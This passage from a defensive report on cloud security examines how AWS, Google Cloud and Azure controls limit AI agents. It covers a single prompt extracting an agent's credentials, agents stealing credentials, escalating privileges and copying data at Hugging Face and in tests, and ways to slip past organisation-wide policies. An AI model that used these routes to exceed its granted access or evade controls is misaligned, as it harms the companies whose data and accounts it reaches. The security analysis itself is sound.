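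Memory had one apparent protection, which was that a caller had to know a memory's identifier to access it. In Unit 42's test, the same role could download files that contained the identifier. Customers should assume that an agent will find any identifier stored somewhere it can read.

The default role also allowed an agent to call any other agent and to use any code interpreter, a tool in which agents run the programs they write. Interpreters have their own roles, which are sometimes more powerful than the agent's. An agent could therefore use another identity's permissions without taking on its role, by instructing an agent or interpreter that already had it. This is the confused deputy problem again, within a single account. No trust policy could have stopped it, because the service had taken on each role for the program it was meant for.

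Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS agreed that the roles did not follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* calls this a failure of authorisation design that no single patch can fix. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* adds that users are now advised to replace the starter toolkit with a newer tool.

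AWS reasonably says that developers need a quick way to experiment. But experiments often become products, and a warning protects only customers who read it before that happens. Unit 42 doesn't report how many production agents use the default role, so we don't know how many customers read the warning in time.

Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had already taken over. The security company Zenity showed how a stranger could take one over. Zenity published its findings as *AgentCorruption* on 8 October 2026 and summarises them as one prompt taking over all AgentCore agents within an account and region. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that anyone who could chat with a single public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with one message. Those credentials gave access to the other agents' source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys for outside services.

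Cornelißen says only the first step is new, and cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. That seems right, and it is why the case matters for conventional controls. A customer can't easily guarantee that a chatbot will never reveal its credentials, but it can decide in advance what those credentials allow.

Getting in has been harder since February. According to Zenity, AWS narrowed the default role between June and the end of September, though AWS does not consider the matter a vulnerability. So a broad default was still in place more than six months after Unit 42 first reported such roles. The narrower default does not change roles that customers have already created, so customers have to find and edit those themselves.

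Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports two flaws that BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileged access, found in AWS's code. A helper for installing software in the code interpreter did not properly check package names, so an attacker who could influence a name could run commands in the interpreter and read its role's credentials. AWS fixed this flaw in version 1.6.1 of its development kit, but BeyondTrust got around the fix, and AWS closed the second gap in version 1.18.1. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

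The isolation between the interpreter and the machine underneath it held, but it did little to protect the credentials, which were inside the isolated area with the attacker. The theft required an interpreter with a role attached, so BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach one where the code doesn't need AWS. Unlike a patch, leaving the role off would also protect against a third flaw in the same helper.

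| | Unit 42 | Zenity | BeyondTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs first | Control of one agent | A chat with one public agent | Influence over a package name |
| What the attacker can reach | Other agents in the account, and stored software | All AgentCore agents in the account and region | Whatever the interpreter's role allows |
| AWS's response | A warning in the documentation | A narrower default role, but no vulnerability in AWS's view | Two numbered vulnerabilities, two patches |

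AWS patched the mistakes in its code as vulnerabilities but treated the broad roles as a customer configuration issue. Either may give an attacker the missing step in an attack path.

### When the provider's own check fails

Even a customer with perfect trust policies depends on the provider to identify callers correctly. In 2025 Microsoft failed to do this in Entra ID, the directory service where its customers keep their users and administrators. Each customer has a separate directory, called a *tenant*. Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered the flaw in July and disclosed it publicly in September, and Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-55241.

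Microsoft's services used special tokens to act for users when they contacted one another. An old directory interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so someone with their own tenant could have acted as any user in almost any other tenant. That included Global Administrators, who control the whole directory and can give themselves access to the company's Azure subscriptions.

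The missing check would have served the same purpose as a source condition in AWS, which ties a request to the customer it comes from. It belonged in Microsoft's own code, so customers could not see that it was missing or add it themselves.

| Customer's control | Could it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Second factor at sign-in | No, because the attacker never had to sign in as the victim |
| Rules about devices and networks (Conditional Access) | No, because they did not apply to these tokens |
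| Least privilege for ordinary users | No, because the attacker could choose an administrator |
| Ending sessions or changing passwords | No, because the tokens lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke them |
| Audit log | In part, because changes left entries but reading the directory did not |
| Backups or accounts under a separate identity system | Yes, for whatever they covered |

The last row is an inference from how the flaw worked, and nobody has tested it. The flaw would have exposed the AWS account of a company that signs in through Entra ID, but not an AWS account with its own administrators. Separate identity systems are a nuisance to run, so few companies will want them for everything. They make most sense for backups and emergency access.

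Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within three days. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but customers can't confirm this from their own logs because an attack would have left little trace there. The repair was far quicker and more complete than the one for AgentCore's default roles, because Microsoft could correct its own interface for every customer at once. An overly broad role stays in each customer's account until somebody there changes it.

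### Separate identities for agents

AWS announced *IAM for agents* on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, every agent, and every helper agent it starts, will get its own verifiable identity and credentials. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in AWS's identity division, as saying that an agent should pick its plan but "definitely not its permissions."

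A few days later, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) described a preview in AWS's IAM service that appears to be the same product. Companies have often let several programs share one role. In the preview, AWS compares a running program's environment with a template the customer has defined, then issues short-lived credentials to that program alone. The credentials follow SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to one hour.

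Giving each agent its own identity limits what an attacker gains by taking over one of them. Suppose three agents need the sets of actions N₁, N₂ and N₃. If they share a role, an attacker who takes over any of them gets N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃. If each has its own identity with only the actions it needs, the attacker gets that agent's set, plus the permissions of any other identities those actions let the attacker reach.

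That depends on limiting each agent to "only the actions it needs". The agents in Unit 42's study already had separate roles, yet each could still reach all the others. Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI* describes a service that AWS had introduced in 2025 to manage agents' identities, but the service did not prevent the broad defaults on the same platform. KBY Technologies likewise warns that an agent with a broad role can do everything the role allows, however precisely AWS can identify the agent.

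Short lifetimes help protect against misuse of credentials left in old files. They help less against an agent that uses a credential immediately, as the OpenAI agents did when a shared key gave them administrator rights on two Hugging Face clusters within a second. An intruder who runs code inside a legitimate agent would presumably also match the template, because the code would run in the expected environment.

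A more ambitious part of the plan concerns the person behind the agent. AWS, as KBY Technologies quotes it, wants each agent to have "no more access than the person it's working for". Written out:

**Allowed(agent acting for a person) = Allowed(agent) ∩ Allowed(person)**

If AWS enforced this rule at every request, it would remove much of the confused deputy problem for agents. A visitor who isn't allowed to see the payroll could not get it by asking a chatbot that has access. To apply the rule, though, AWS needs to know who the agent is acting for, and a chatbot that serves thousands of anonymous visitors may not have that information.

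A related AWS feature, trusted identity propagation, can pass this information along. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates this for agents that run on engineers' laptops. The log entry for each request shows the engineer, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop. A policy can use the same details to allow a request from the engineer but refuse it from the engineer's agent. The weak point is the detection of agents, which relies on traces that ordinary agents leave openly. Steele calls it best-effort and says that a malicious agent could avoid it. The design is useful for finding out which agent deleted a file by mistake, but it is not a reliable way to stop an agent that hides.

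Much about IAM for agents is still unclear. On 2 December KBY Technologies could find no price, no date for general release and no explanation of how the new identities relate to existing roles. 林 has since reported that the preview is free, that it covers AgentCore and AWS's Kubernetes service, and that an organisation can manage the identities centrally across its accounts. How the identities relate to existing roles matters most for security. If they replace broad roles by default, they would remove the kind of weakness Unit 42 and Zenity found. If they are added on top of those roles, customers will still have to narrow each role themselves.

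## Do organisation-wide limits hold when an account has been taken over?

An attacker who follows an escalation path to its end becomes an administrator of the account. The account's own controls then offer little protection, because an administrator can rewrite its identity policies, trust policies and permissions boundaries. Only the limits the customer has set from outside the account remain.

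### Why an administrator can't remove an SCP

Every AWS organisation has one *management account*, which creates the organisation and sets its policies. The other accounts are *member accounts*, which a company can group into organisational units. It can attach an SCP to the whole organisation, a unit or a single account.

The administrator of a member account can change every policy inside that account, but not the SCP, which is set outside it. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that the limit applies even to the account's root user and to a user with permission for every action on every resource. An action must also be allowed by the SCPs at every level above the account, so a permissive policy on one account can't override a strict one on the whole organisation.

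This gives a guarantee that least privilege can't. Let C be the set of actions left after the SCPs at every level. The power of a stolen identity u, as defined earlier, is everything that the identities in Reach(u) can do between them. If the same SCPs bind all of those identities, then:

**Allowed(v) ⊆ C for every v in Reach(u), so Power(u) ⊆ C**

An agent that has taken over an account can chain the account's roles, create new administrators and rewrite their policies, but it still can't do anything that the organisation's service control policies (SCPs) don't allow. To get past the SCPs, it has to gain access to an identity they don't bind or stop them from applying to the account.

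Companies mostly use SCPs to forbid things nobody should need to do. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (Amazon VPC)* includes one that stops anyone from deleting records of network traffic. Another stops users from giving a private network a new direct connection to the internet, but it leaves existing connections open, so an agent that finds one can still use it.

A third common use is to deny requests in regions where the company has no business, since an intruder's machines could run there unnoticed for a long time. AWS's *Best practices for member accounts* gives an SCP that denies a member account's root user every action except repairing a storage bucket whose policy has locked everyone out.

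### Identities and requests that an SCP does not limit

An SCP never grants permission, so adding one can't open access by mistake. AWS documents several gaps in what it restricts, though:

- **The management account.** SCPs have no effect on its users and roles.
- **Service-linked roles.** An AWS service uses a role of this kind to act for the customer, and no SCP limits it.
- **Outsiders.** If a bucket's policy admits a user from another company's account, the bucket owner's SCPs don't apply to that user.
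- **A few particular tasks.** These include signing up for a support plan as the root user, and they matter little here.

An agent can't normally assume a service-linked role, because only the linked service can. It might still get the service to act on its behalf, which would be another confused deputy problem. How often that would bypass a real SCP is unknown.

Attackers have also begun avoiding SCPs by removing member accounts they control from the organisation, according to AWS's *CIRT insights*, written by the team that helps customers during security incidents. The account keeps its data and machines, but the organisation's SCPs, central logging and billing alerts no longer cover it.

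This is indirect evidence that SCPs work, because an intruder who could ignore them would have less reason to leave. It also means that an SCP that forbids deleting logs may stop applying to an account unless another SCP forbids the account from leaving the organisation. AWS recommends the SCP against leaving to every customer and says it has minimal effect on normal operations. In July 2026, Classmethod (2026) manually attached it to a test organisation and confirmed that AWS then refused a member account's request to leave.

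AWS now attaches this SCP automatically, along with a ban on closing accounts, but only to organisations created through its web console after 10 July 2026. Customers have to add it themselves to older organisations and to new ones they create with scripts. AWS gives no figure for how many have done so.

### What RCPs add

A company can close the gap for outsiders with an RCP that refuses all requests for its stored files from outside the organisation. AWS still refuses outsiders even if an administrator then rewrites a bucket's policy to admit them.

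RCPs also cover the service that issues credentials for roles, so a company can stop outsiders from taking on its roles even when a careless trust policy would let them. It has to make exceptions for vendors and outside systems such as GitHub, but it can keep those exceptions in one place.

The number of services that RCPs cover has grown quickly since AWS launched them in November 2024 for five services, including file storage, encryption keys and stored secrets. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists 25 services in its general edition and 62 in its edition for the company's European Sovereign Cloud. The longer list splits some products into several entries, so the difference in coverage is somewhat smaller than 37 services.

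The 62 include message queues, databases such as DynamoDB, and the tools that build and deploy software. They don't include Lambda, which runs small on-demand programs, or RDS, which runs conventional databases. They also exclude Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, and the AgentCore platform whose default roles were so broad. For the excluded services, the customer still depends on each resource's own policy.

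RCPs have exemptions much like those of SCPs. They don't protect resources in the management account, limit service-linked roles or apply to the encryption keys that AWS manages for its customers. An RCP that only checks whether the caller belongs to the organisation doesn't stop a thief with a member's stolen credentials, because the thief's requests pass that check.

### Four requests from an administrator

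Suppose a retailer keeps its online shop in a member account. SCPs on the whole organisation forbid deleting network logs, using any region outside Europe and leaving the organisation. An RCP blocks requests for stored files from anyone outside the organisation. An agent has taken over an administrator in the shop's account. The administrator's own policy allows everything, and the agent makes four requests. The last column shows the results if the agent had instead taken over an administrator in the management account and made the same requests for that account's resources.

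| Request | In the member account | In the management account |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the network logs | Refused by an SCP | Allowed |
| Start a machine in Brazil | Refused by an SCP | Allowed |
| Let an outside account read a bucket of customer files | Allowed, but the RCP refuses the outsider's requests for the files | Allowed, and the outsider can read the files |
| Delete the customer database | Allowed | Allowed |

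In the member account, the first two refusals are explicit denials, so the agent would still be refused if it created a new administrator and tried again. AWS allows the third request because no SCP forbids changing a bucket's policy. The RCP applies only when the outsider requests a file.

The fourth request would do the retailer the most damage, and no organisation-wide limit prevents it. The retailer could add an SCP against deleting databases, but its engineers sometimes need to delete one, so the rule would need an exception. An SCP limits what an attacker can do with a captured account only where somebody has anticipated the action and can forbid it without blocking necessary work.

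All four requests succeed in the management account. An administrator there can also change the SCPs so that AWS allows the first two requests in the shop's account too. Restoring the limits could take some time. If somebody switches SCPs off for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them, and switching the feature back on doesn't reattach them.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud divides the work of SCPs and RCPs among several policies:

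| Policy | Where the customer attaches it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google deny policy | Organisation, folder or project | Who may use particular permissions on the resources below |
| Google organisation policy | Organisation, folder or project | Which services and configurations people may use |
| Google principal access boundary | A set of identities | Which resources those identities can reach |
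| Azure Policy | A group of subscriptions, or one subscription | Mainly how people may configure resources |

In Google Cloud, the closest match for an SCP is a deny policy. Google Cloud's *IAM policy types* explains that a deny policy applies to everything below the level where it is attached, so a project owner can't escape a denial set for the whole organisation. An inherited policy that denied changes to storage access rules would have blocked the last step Zealot took to reach its data.

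According to Google Cloud, an organisation policy can also restrict which roles anyone may grant. This could block some escalation paths by stopping an identity from granting itself a more powerful role.

The access boundary has no exact organisation-level counterpart in AWS. By default, a Google identity is eligible to access any Google Cloud resource, including another company's if that company's policies allow it. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* suggests confining a company's identities to its own resources, which makes it harder for an attacker to copy data to an outside project. But Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* warns that these boundaries block only some permissions, so a customer has to check that the ones it cares about are covered.

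In Azure, an owner of one subscription can't remove a policy that the company has assigned to the management group above it. Azure Policy can block the creation of a machine in a forbidden region or a storage account that is open to the internet. It generally doesn't control who can read the data in that storage account, so it limits a compromised administrator account less than an AWS service control policy (SCP) does.

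Google Cloud and Azure have no exempt account like AWS's management account, but both have identities that can change the top-level policies, such as Global Administrators in Entra ID. An attacker who takes over one of these identities can remove the limits before doing anything else.

### Do exceptions make broad denials worthless?

Many engineers dislike organisation-wide denials because one mistake can stop work in every account at once. AWS strongly recommends against attaching an SCP to the whole organisation without thorough testing, and suggests moving accounts under a new policy one at a time or in small groups. In a new organisation, a default SCP allows everything. If an administrator removes it without a replacement, every action in the member accounts fails.

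Native, a cloud security vendor, says the automated pipelines that build and deploy software are usually the first thing to break when a company applies a Google organisation policy too broadly. Google offers a trial mode that records violations without blocking them. AWS customers can check which services each account has used recently, but this won't show a service that the company needs only in an emergency.

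So companies write exceptions to organisation-wide limits. The region ban in AWS's *General examples* exempts global AWS services, whose requests go to a region in the United States wherever the customer is. Without that exemption, a European company that denied all requests outside Europe would lose those services. The example also exempts two administrator roles.

The exempt services add little risk, because the company needs them anyway, but the exempt roles are more dangerous. If an agent can take on one of them, Reach(u) contains an identity that the denial doesn't apply to, and the guarantee no longer holds. An administrator of the member account may also be able to change who can take on an exempt role there. The company therefore has to protect that role with another SCP, or an attacker who controls the account may be able to use the role to bypass the denial.

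AWS has made it easier to write narrow rules. In September 2025, AWS (2025) gave SCPs the full policy language, so a customer can now, for example, allow access only to particular resources or under particular conditions. In May 2026, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs a customer can attach at one level from 5 to 10 and doubled the maximum size of each to 10,240 characters. Together, these increases raise the limit on policy text at each level from 25,600 to 102,400 characters.

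More room for policy text helps a company that previously had to write one crude denial because a precise one didn't fit. But longer policies also give people more chances to make mistakes, which an agent can look for by testing every clause.

The objection is strongest against denials that touch everyday work, such as a ban on deleting databases, and much weaker against a ban on leaving the organisation or destroying logs. Almost nobody needs to do these things, so the bans need few exceptions, and they matter most after a takeover. For the occasional account that does have to leave, AWS describes first moving it, with approval, to a separate organisational unit. The management account can also remove a member account directly.

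### Protecting the account that SCPs don't bind

SCPs don't limit the management account, so its security depends on having few ways into it. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* advises customers to give access only to administrators who need to change the organisation, and to run no ordinary software there. Customers should also regularly review who has access to its root user's email address, phone number and second factor, since whoever controls these may be able to reset the password.

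Running no software in the management account is probably the most useful of these measures against an agent. A web application there would have a role that no SCP limits, and a flaw in it could give an attacker that role's credentials. A deployment system in another account is nearly as dangerous if it can assume a powerful role in the management account.

AWS also advises moving tasks out of the management account by making a member account a *delegated administrator*, which can manage a particular service for the whole organisation. SCPs apply to that account, but its powers extend beyond its own resources. According to AWS, a delegated administrator can approve an account leaving the organisation.

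In *Out of Sight, Beneath the Surface*, Zamir (2025), a researcher at the security testing company Cymulate, shows how an attacker could, under certain conditions, have gone from one compromised account to control of the whole organisation. The attack combined a delegated administrator with a ready-made AWS policy that granted too many permissions. Companies should therefore guard delegated administrators almost as closely as the management account.

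Real intruders already interfere with organisation-wide settings. Datadog Security Labs describes one who switched off a series of AWS services that a company had connected to its organisation, in the order the web console lists them. The researchers couldn't work out why, because the change affected only new accounts. One theory was that the intruder planned to add an account that would escape some security controls.

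AWS is trying out a new service, for a limited number of customers, that would remove some of this risk. AWS manages the organisation's SCPs itself, and the customer can't change the one that stops its users from leaving the organisation. Even an attacker who took over the customer's most powerful user couldn't lift that limit. Large companies may find this too rigid, because they would depend on AWS to correct a rule that broke their software.

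### Skyhawk's takeover in seconds

Skyhawk Security (2026) sells an AI system that simulates attacks on its customers' clouds. On 29 June 2026 it announced that the system had taken over a financial company's production AWS organisation in seconds. Starting from a role with few privileges, the system combined permissions that the company had granted deliberately. Skyhawk says that the company followed good practice and that the company's cloud security product showed no critical findings. A static map of attack paths had shown no route to control of the organisation.

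The announcement doesn't name the company, list the steps or say which permissions the system combined, although it refers readers to a fuller account on Skyhawk's website. It also doesn't mention SCPs, so a reader can't tell whether the company had any, whether they blocked some of the system's requests or whether the path avoided them. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) points out that a vendor was describing a test of its own product on an unnamed client, and that nobody could independently verify the result.

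*Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a simulation that began with low-level access in a production environment. But Skyhawk says its product runs simulations against a digital model of the customer's cloud, so AWS may not have received any of the requests. In another passage, the announcement says only that the system *found* the path in seconds.

If the attack took place in a model, the reported seconds are the time a program took to search a copy of the company's settings, and AWS's decision engine received no requests to refuse. The result would still be useful because the attack path may well have been real. But an attacker with one stolen role would first have to collect those settings, which takes requests and time. The lack of alerts, which Expert Insights also reports, would mean little because searching a model produces no activity to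 detect.

Skyhawk's claim that there was "no excessive permission to remove" is hard to accept as stated. If a role with few privileges leads to control of the organisation, the combination of permissions was excessive, even if each one had a legitimate purpose. Skyhawk also says the attack needed no frontier AI model. This suggests that more attackers could carry it out, but it also makes the test weaker evidence about what advanced agents can do.

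Taken literally, controlling an organisation means controlling its management account, or a delegated administrator account with enough power over the other accounts. Skyhawk's result therefore suggests that an ordinary role at this company led, through several steps, to one of those accounts. If it led to the management account, no SCP could have limited the final stage. An SCP could still have blocked an earlier step in a member account, for example by forbidding changes to the roles the path relied on.

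Almost no one has publicly tested agents against SCPs. AISI hasn't published the steps its agent took through AWS, and Unit 42 ran Zealot on Google Cloud, which has no SCPs. Classmethod's check involved a person and a single request. Confidence in SCPs rests mainly on their design and on AWS's proof that a matching denial always overrides an allow in its engine. Those are good reasons to expect a simple denial to hold, but they are little evidence of how SCPs perform in a real organisation with dozens of exceptions and several delegated administrators.

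## Do network conditions stop stolen credentials?

SCPs and RCPs can also refuse a request because of where it comes from. This matters for stolen credentials because cloud providers deliberately put their interfaces on the public internet. Datadog points out that an attacker can use a stolen credential from anywhere unless a policy prevents it. The agents at Hugging Face stole a machine's credentials and used them from two outside hosting companies.

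### Three controls that are easy to confuse

| Control | What it decides | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound rule | Who can connect to a machine | Hugging Face's main database, where the agents' connections timed out |
| Outbound rule | Where a machine may send traffic | OpenAI's firewall, which blocked a direct connection to the internet |
| Network condition | Whether the provider accepts a credential from a given network | Hugging Face had no such check on the machine credentials that the agents reused |

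A company can have one of these controls and still be exposed for lack of another. Suppose it gives all its machines private addresses and blocks their outbound traffic. Someone who finds one of its access keys in a public file can still use the key from their own laptop, because those requests go directly to AWS. A network condition could block them. But it wouldn't protect a database that is open to the internet and accepts a password, because logging in with a password doesn't involve a request to AWS.

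### Conditions on address, network and endpoint

AWS records how each request reached it, and policies can test three of the details:

- **Source address:** the public internet address the request came from.
- **Private network:** the customer's own closed-off section of AWS's network, which AWS calls a virtual private cloud (VPC).
- **Private endpoint:** a connection from a private network to an AWS service that avoids the public internet.

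According to AWS, a request through a private endpoint carries the second and third details but no source address. A request over the public internet has a source address but neither of the others. A company with both kinds of traffic therefore has to test for both. In guidance updated in November 2025, AWS gives an example rule for stored files that works like this:

**Refused = (address is not the company's) ∧ (endpoint is not the organisation's) ∧ (no AWS service is making the request)**

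In this rule, a detail missing from the request counts as a mismatch. An office computer passes because of its address, and a machine in the company's private network passes because of its endpoint. The attacker's laptop has the wrong address and no endpoint, so AWS refuses its requests. AWS refuses a request only when every part of the rule is true, so each added exception gives requests another way to pass.

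The rule is also a denial, so no grant can override it. The condition on the contractor's write permission in the earlier example was weaker, because a second policy could have allowed writing from anywhere.

A company can put such a rule in an RCP, to protect its resources, or in an SCP, to restrict its identities. AWS recommends starting with the resources. Restricting identities is harder because many AWS services take on a customer's role and send requests from AWS's own network. AWS therefore suggests restricting only the identities whose credentials an attacker is most likely to obtain and misuse.

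### Tying credentials to one machine

A stricter check compares the request with the credential itself. When AWS issues temporary credentials to a rented machine, it embeds the machine's private network and private address in them. Anyone who copies the credentials copies these details too. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* describes an SCP that compares them with the network and address the request actually comes from:

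**Accepted = (network of request = network of issue) ∧ (address of request = address of issue)**

The customer doesn't have to list any networks, because AWS fills in both sides of each comparison.

Suppose a company's reporting server has the private address 10.0.0.5 and a role that is allowed to read sales files. An agent has stolen the role's temporary credentials. The table shows what happens when somebody uses them to read a file.

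| Where the request comes from | No condition | Network must match | Network and address must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting server, through a private endpoint | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The reporting server, over the public internet | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Another machine in the same network, through a private endpoint | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| An outside host | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

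What the agents did with Hugging Face's machine credentials matches the last row, so it is the kind of theft the binding is designed to stop. An agent that repeated the request from a thousand outside hosts would still be denied, because none of them is in the right network.

As the second row shows, AWS refuses even the rightful machine if its request doesn't go through a private endpoint, so the company has to set up endpoints for the services its machines use. Some services don't have a private endpoint, and AWS shows how to exempt them from the rule. If the company exempts them, a stolen credential works on those services from anywhere.

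The address check is only safe together with the network check, because many private networks use the same addresses. AWS's advice about the network check is slightly inconsistent. The post on credential binding calls network identifiers globally unique, but the November 2025 guidance warns that the same identifier might exist in several regions and recommends checking the region as well.

The important limit, shown in the first row, is that an agent running code on the reporting server can use the credentials there, and AWS will accept every request that the role's policies allow. The binding still helps the defender, because if the credentials only work from one machine, disconnecting it makes any stolen copies useless.

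The binding covers only credentials that AWS issues to rented machines, not users' long-lived access keys, which don't belong to any machine. A company can restrict those keys to expected networks, but any machine on those networks can still use them. Datadog found that among AWS users with active access keys, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

Companies can exempt a role from the binding by giving it a tag, a label that policies can read. AWS warns customers to protect these tags, since anyone who can change them may be able to exempt a role. A binding in an SCP also has no effect in the management account, where Datadog found that 14% of organisations run rented machines, up from 9% a year earlier.

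### Google Cloud's perimeter

Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls let a customer draw a *perimeter* around a group of projects. According to Google Cloud, services inside the perimeter can communicate freely, but by default it blocks requests that cross it in either direction. An attacker using a stolen credential from an unauthorised network therefore can't reach the data, even if a careless access policy has made it public. Someone inside the perimeter also can't copy a file to a bucket outside it.

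That second protection matters against an agent that already has valid access. The AWS rules described so far restrict where a request comes from, and a customer needs further policies to control where data goes. A VPC Service Controls perimeter, however, doesn't restrict copying within it. If the dataset that Zealot copied and the new storage it used had been inside one perimeter, the controls would have allowed the copy, though they might still have stopped Zealot from moving the data to storage outside.

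Google Cloud also warns that the perimeter does not fully control metadata, such as bucket names. These names can help an intruder, as the dataset's label helped Zealot.

The perimeter covers only the Google services that support it, and it doesn't block access to other companies' services on the internet. Customers can open it to particular identities, networks or projects through rules for incoming and outgoing requests. As with the AWS conditions, an agent that gains access to one of those exceptions can use it to get through. Google also suggests setting up a decoy perimeter and watching for attempts to probe it. This may suit this kind of attacker, because an agent that tries everything it can list seems more likely than a selective human to touch a decoy, though Google gives no results.

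### What the hardened metadata service prevents

Binding credentials to a network limits where they work if stolen. A separate control makes them harder to steal from the metadata service, the address from which a rented machine gets its credentials.

Only software on the machine can reach that address directly. But a web application may fetch pages or pictures for its visitors, and a flaw may let a visitor choose an internal address. The application then requests the machine's credentials and passes them to the visitor. Engineers call this *server-side request forgery*. The original metadata service is an easy target because it answers one simple request.

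AWS introduced a second version, IMDSv2, in 2019. A program must first ask for a secret token and then include the token in every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how this guards against four weaknesses:

- **Misconfigured web application firewalls.** The first request has to be of a type that websites rarely use, and most of these firewalls don't pass it on.
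- **Misconfigured proxies**, which forward visitors' requests to internal servers. The service refuses to give a token to a request with the label that proxies normally add.
- **Request forgery.** The attacker has to control more than the address the application contacts, because the first request must be of the right type and the second must contain the token.
- **Machines that accidentally act as routers.** By default, the reply with the token can't travel beyond the machine.

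AWS says its analysis of real flaws found that the token scheme stops the vast majority of request forgery. AWS gives no percentage, and the analysis is seven years old. An agent that can test many applications quickly will probably find some cases that the scheme doesn't stop.

Datadog reports that Google Cloud and Azure enforce comparable protection by default, but Zealot still obtained credentials through request forgery on Google Cloud. Customers therefore shouldn't treat such protection as complete. Because the flaw was planted, the result doesn't show how often the protection fails.

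IMDSv2 does not stop code already running on the machine from getting a token, because it cannot distinguish a program the company installed from one an intruder started. The agents at Hugging Face could request a token once they could run their own code on a worker. Malicious software packages can do the same. Datadog describes malware that spreads through such packages and looks for temporary credentials in the metadata service, among other places.

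The token works only on the machine that requested it, but the credentials a program obtains with it can be used elsewhere unless a policy restricts where they work. A company that wants both protections has to configure each one.

### Why containers need a separate block

Many companies run several programs on one machine, each in its own *container*, which partly isolates it from the others. In Kubernetes, one or more containers form a *pod*. Each pod can have its own role, so a program that resizes pictures needn't have the permissions of one that handles payments.

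The metadata service can undo this separation. AWS warns that if pods can reach it, their containers also have access to the machine's role and may be able to get the roles of other pods on the same machine. If the customer blocks that access, a container can get credentials only for its own role. An agent that takes over the picture program then has to find another way to reach the payments role.

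Requiring IMDSv2 isn't enough to keep pods from stealing a worker node's credentials, according to Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*. The customer also has to set the *hop limit* to 1. The hop limit is the number of network steps the reply with the token may travel, and a container is usually one step further away than the machine itself. Datadog suggests a Kubernetes network rule as a second layer.

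Default settings can leave a machine's credentials within reach of its containers. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that machine images marked as needing IMDSv2 also set the hop limit to 2, unless the account or the person launching the machine chooses another value. AWS notes that a limit of 1 can cause problems for containers, so the higher limit avoids breaking software. But a company that sees "IMDSv2 required" in its settings might wrongly conclude that its containers can't reach the credentials.

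Pods that share the machine's own network connection can still reach the metadata service whatever the hop limit, and so, presumably, can an agent that escapes from its container and takes full control of the machine. Delinea's view that blocking the workers' access was the most useful single change at Hugging Face is still plausible, because the agents would have had to escape the container before getting the machine's credentials.

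Customers can turn off the metadata service completely on machines that don't need it. Programs that rely on it will stop working, so AWS recommends careful testing first.

### How many customers use these controls?

In 2024, Datadog found that 32% of rented AWS machines required IMDSv2. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that about half did by 2025, though older machines were less likely to. Datadog's November 2026 study has no newer figure.

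Machines in the other half may support version 2 and still accept version 1, and an attacker will use whichever is easier. AWS lets a customer enforce IMDSv2 for a whole account in a region, which causes any launch that permits version 1 to fail. But according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, this doesn't affect machines already running with version 1, so somebody has to find and change them.

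Datadog's 2026 study found that 55% of organisations on AWS had *data perimeters*, up from 40% in 2025. These are policies that restrict access to trusted accounts or networks.

| Where the organisation sets the perimeter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Private endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These figures overstate how many organisations check the network. Datadog counted an organisation if any statement in one of these policies used any condition from a list, and most of those conditions concern accounts, not networks. An organisation was counted even if it only had a rule on a single bucket about which account may use it. The share of organisations with a network condition on all their important data must be lower than 55%, and is probably much lower.

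The low rates for SCPs and RCPs matter more against an agent than against an intruder in a hurry. A company that protects its buckets one at a time may miss some, and an agent can try the stolen credential on every bucket it can list. An RCP covers all the buckets at once. The rates come from Datadog's own customers, who may pay more attention to these controls than most companies do.

### Requests that AWS makes for the customer

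Network conditions need exceptions largely because many requests trigger others. For example, when a program uploads an encrypted file, the storage service requests a key from the encryption service. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes how the storage service passes along the customer's identity and permissions with that request. The second request comes from AWS's network, and AWS does not preserve which private network or endpoint the first one used.

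A simple network rule can break ordinary work. In an example from AWS, a company's policy blocks any use of an encryption key from outside the company's IP addresses. The company's machines then can't use their encrypted disks, because the request to unlock a disk comes from the AWS service that runs them.

Customers avoid this by exempting requests that an AWS service makes on somebody's behalf. The exemption is reasonable if the first request had to pass its own network check. If it didn't, an intruder outside the network may be able to get a service to do what the intruder can't do directly, which is the confused deputy problem again. The safest arrangement is to check the first request whichever service it goes to, but incomplete support makes that difficult. For instance, AWS lists only 36 services that support its newer private network condition, although an older version is more widely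 available.

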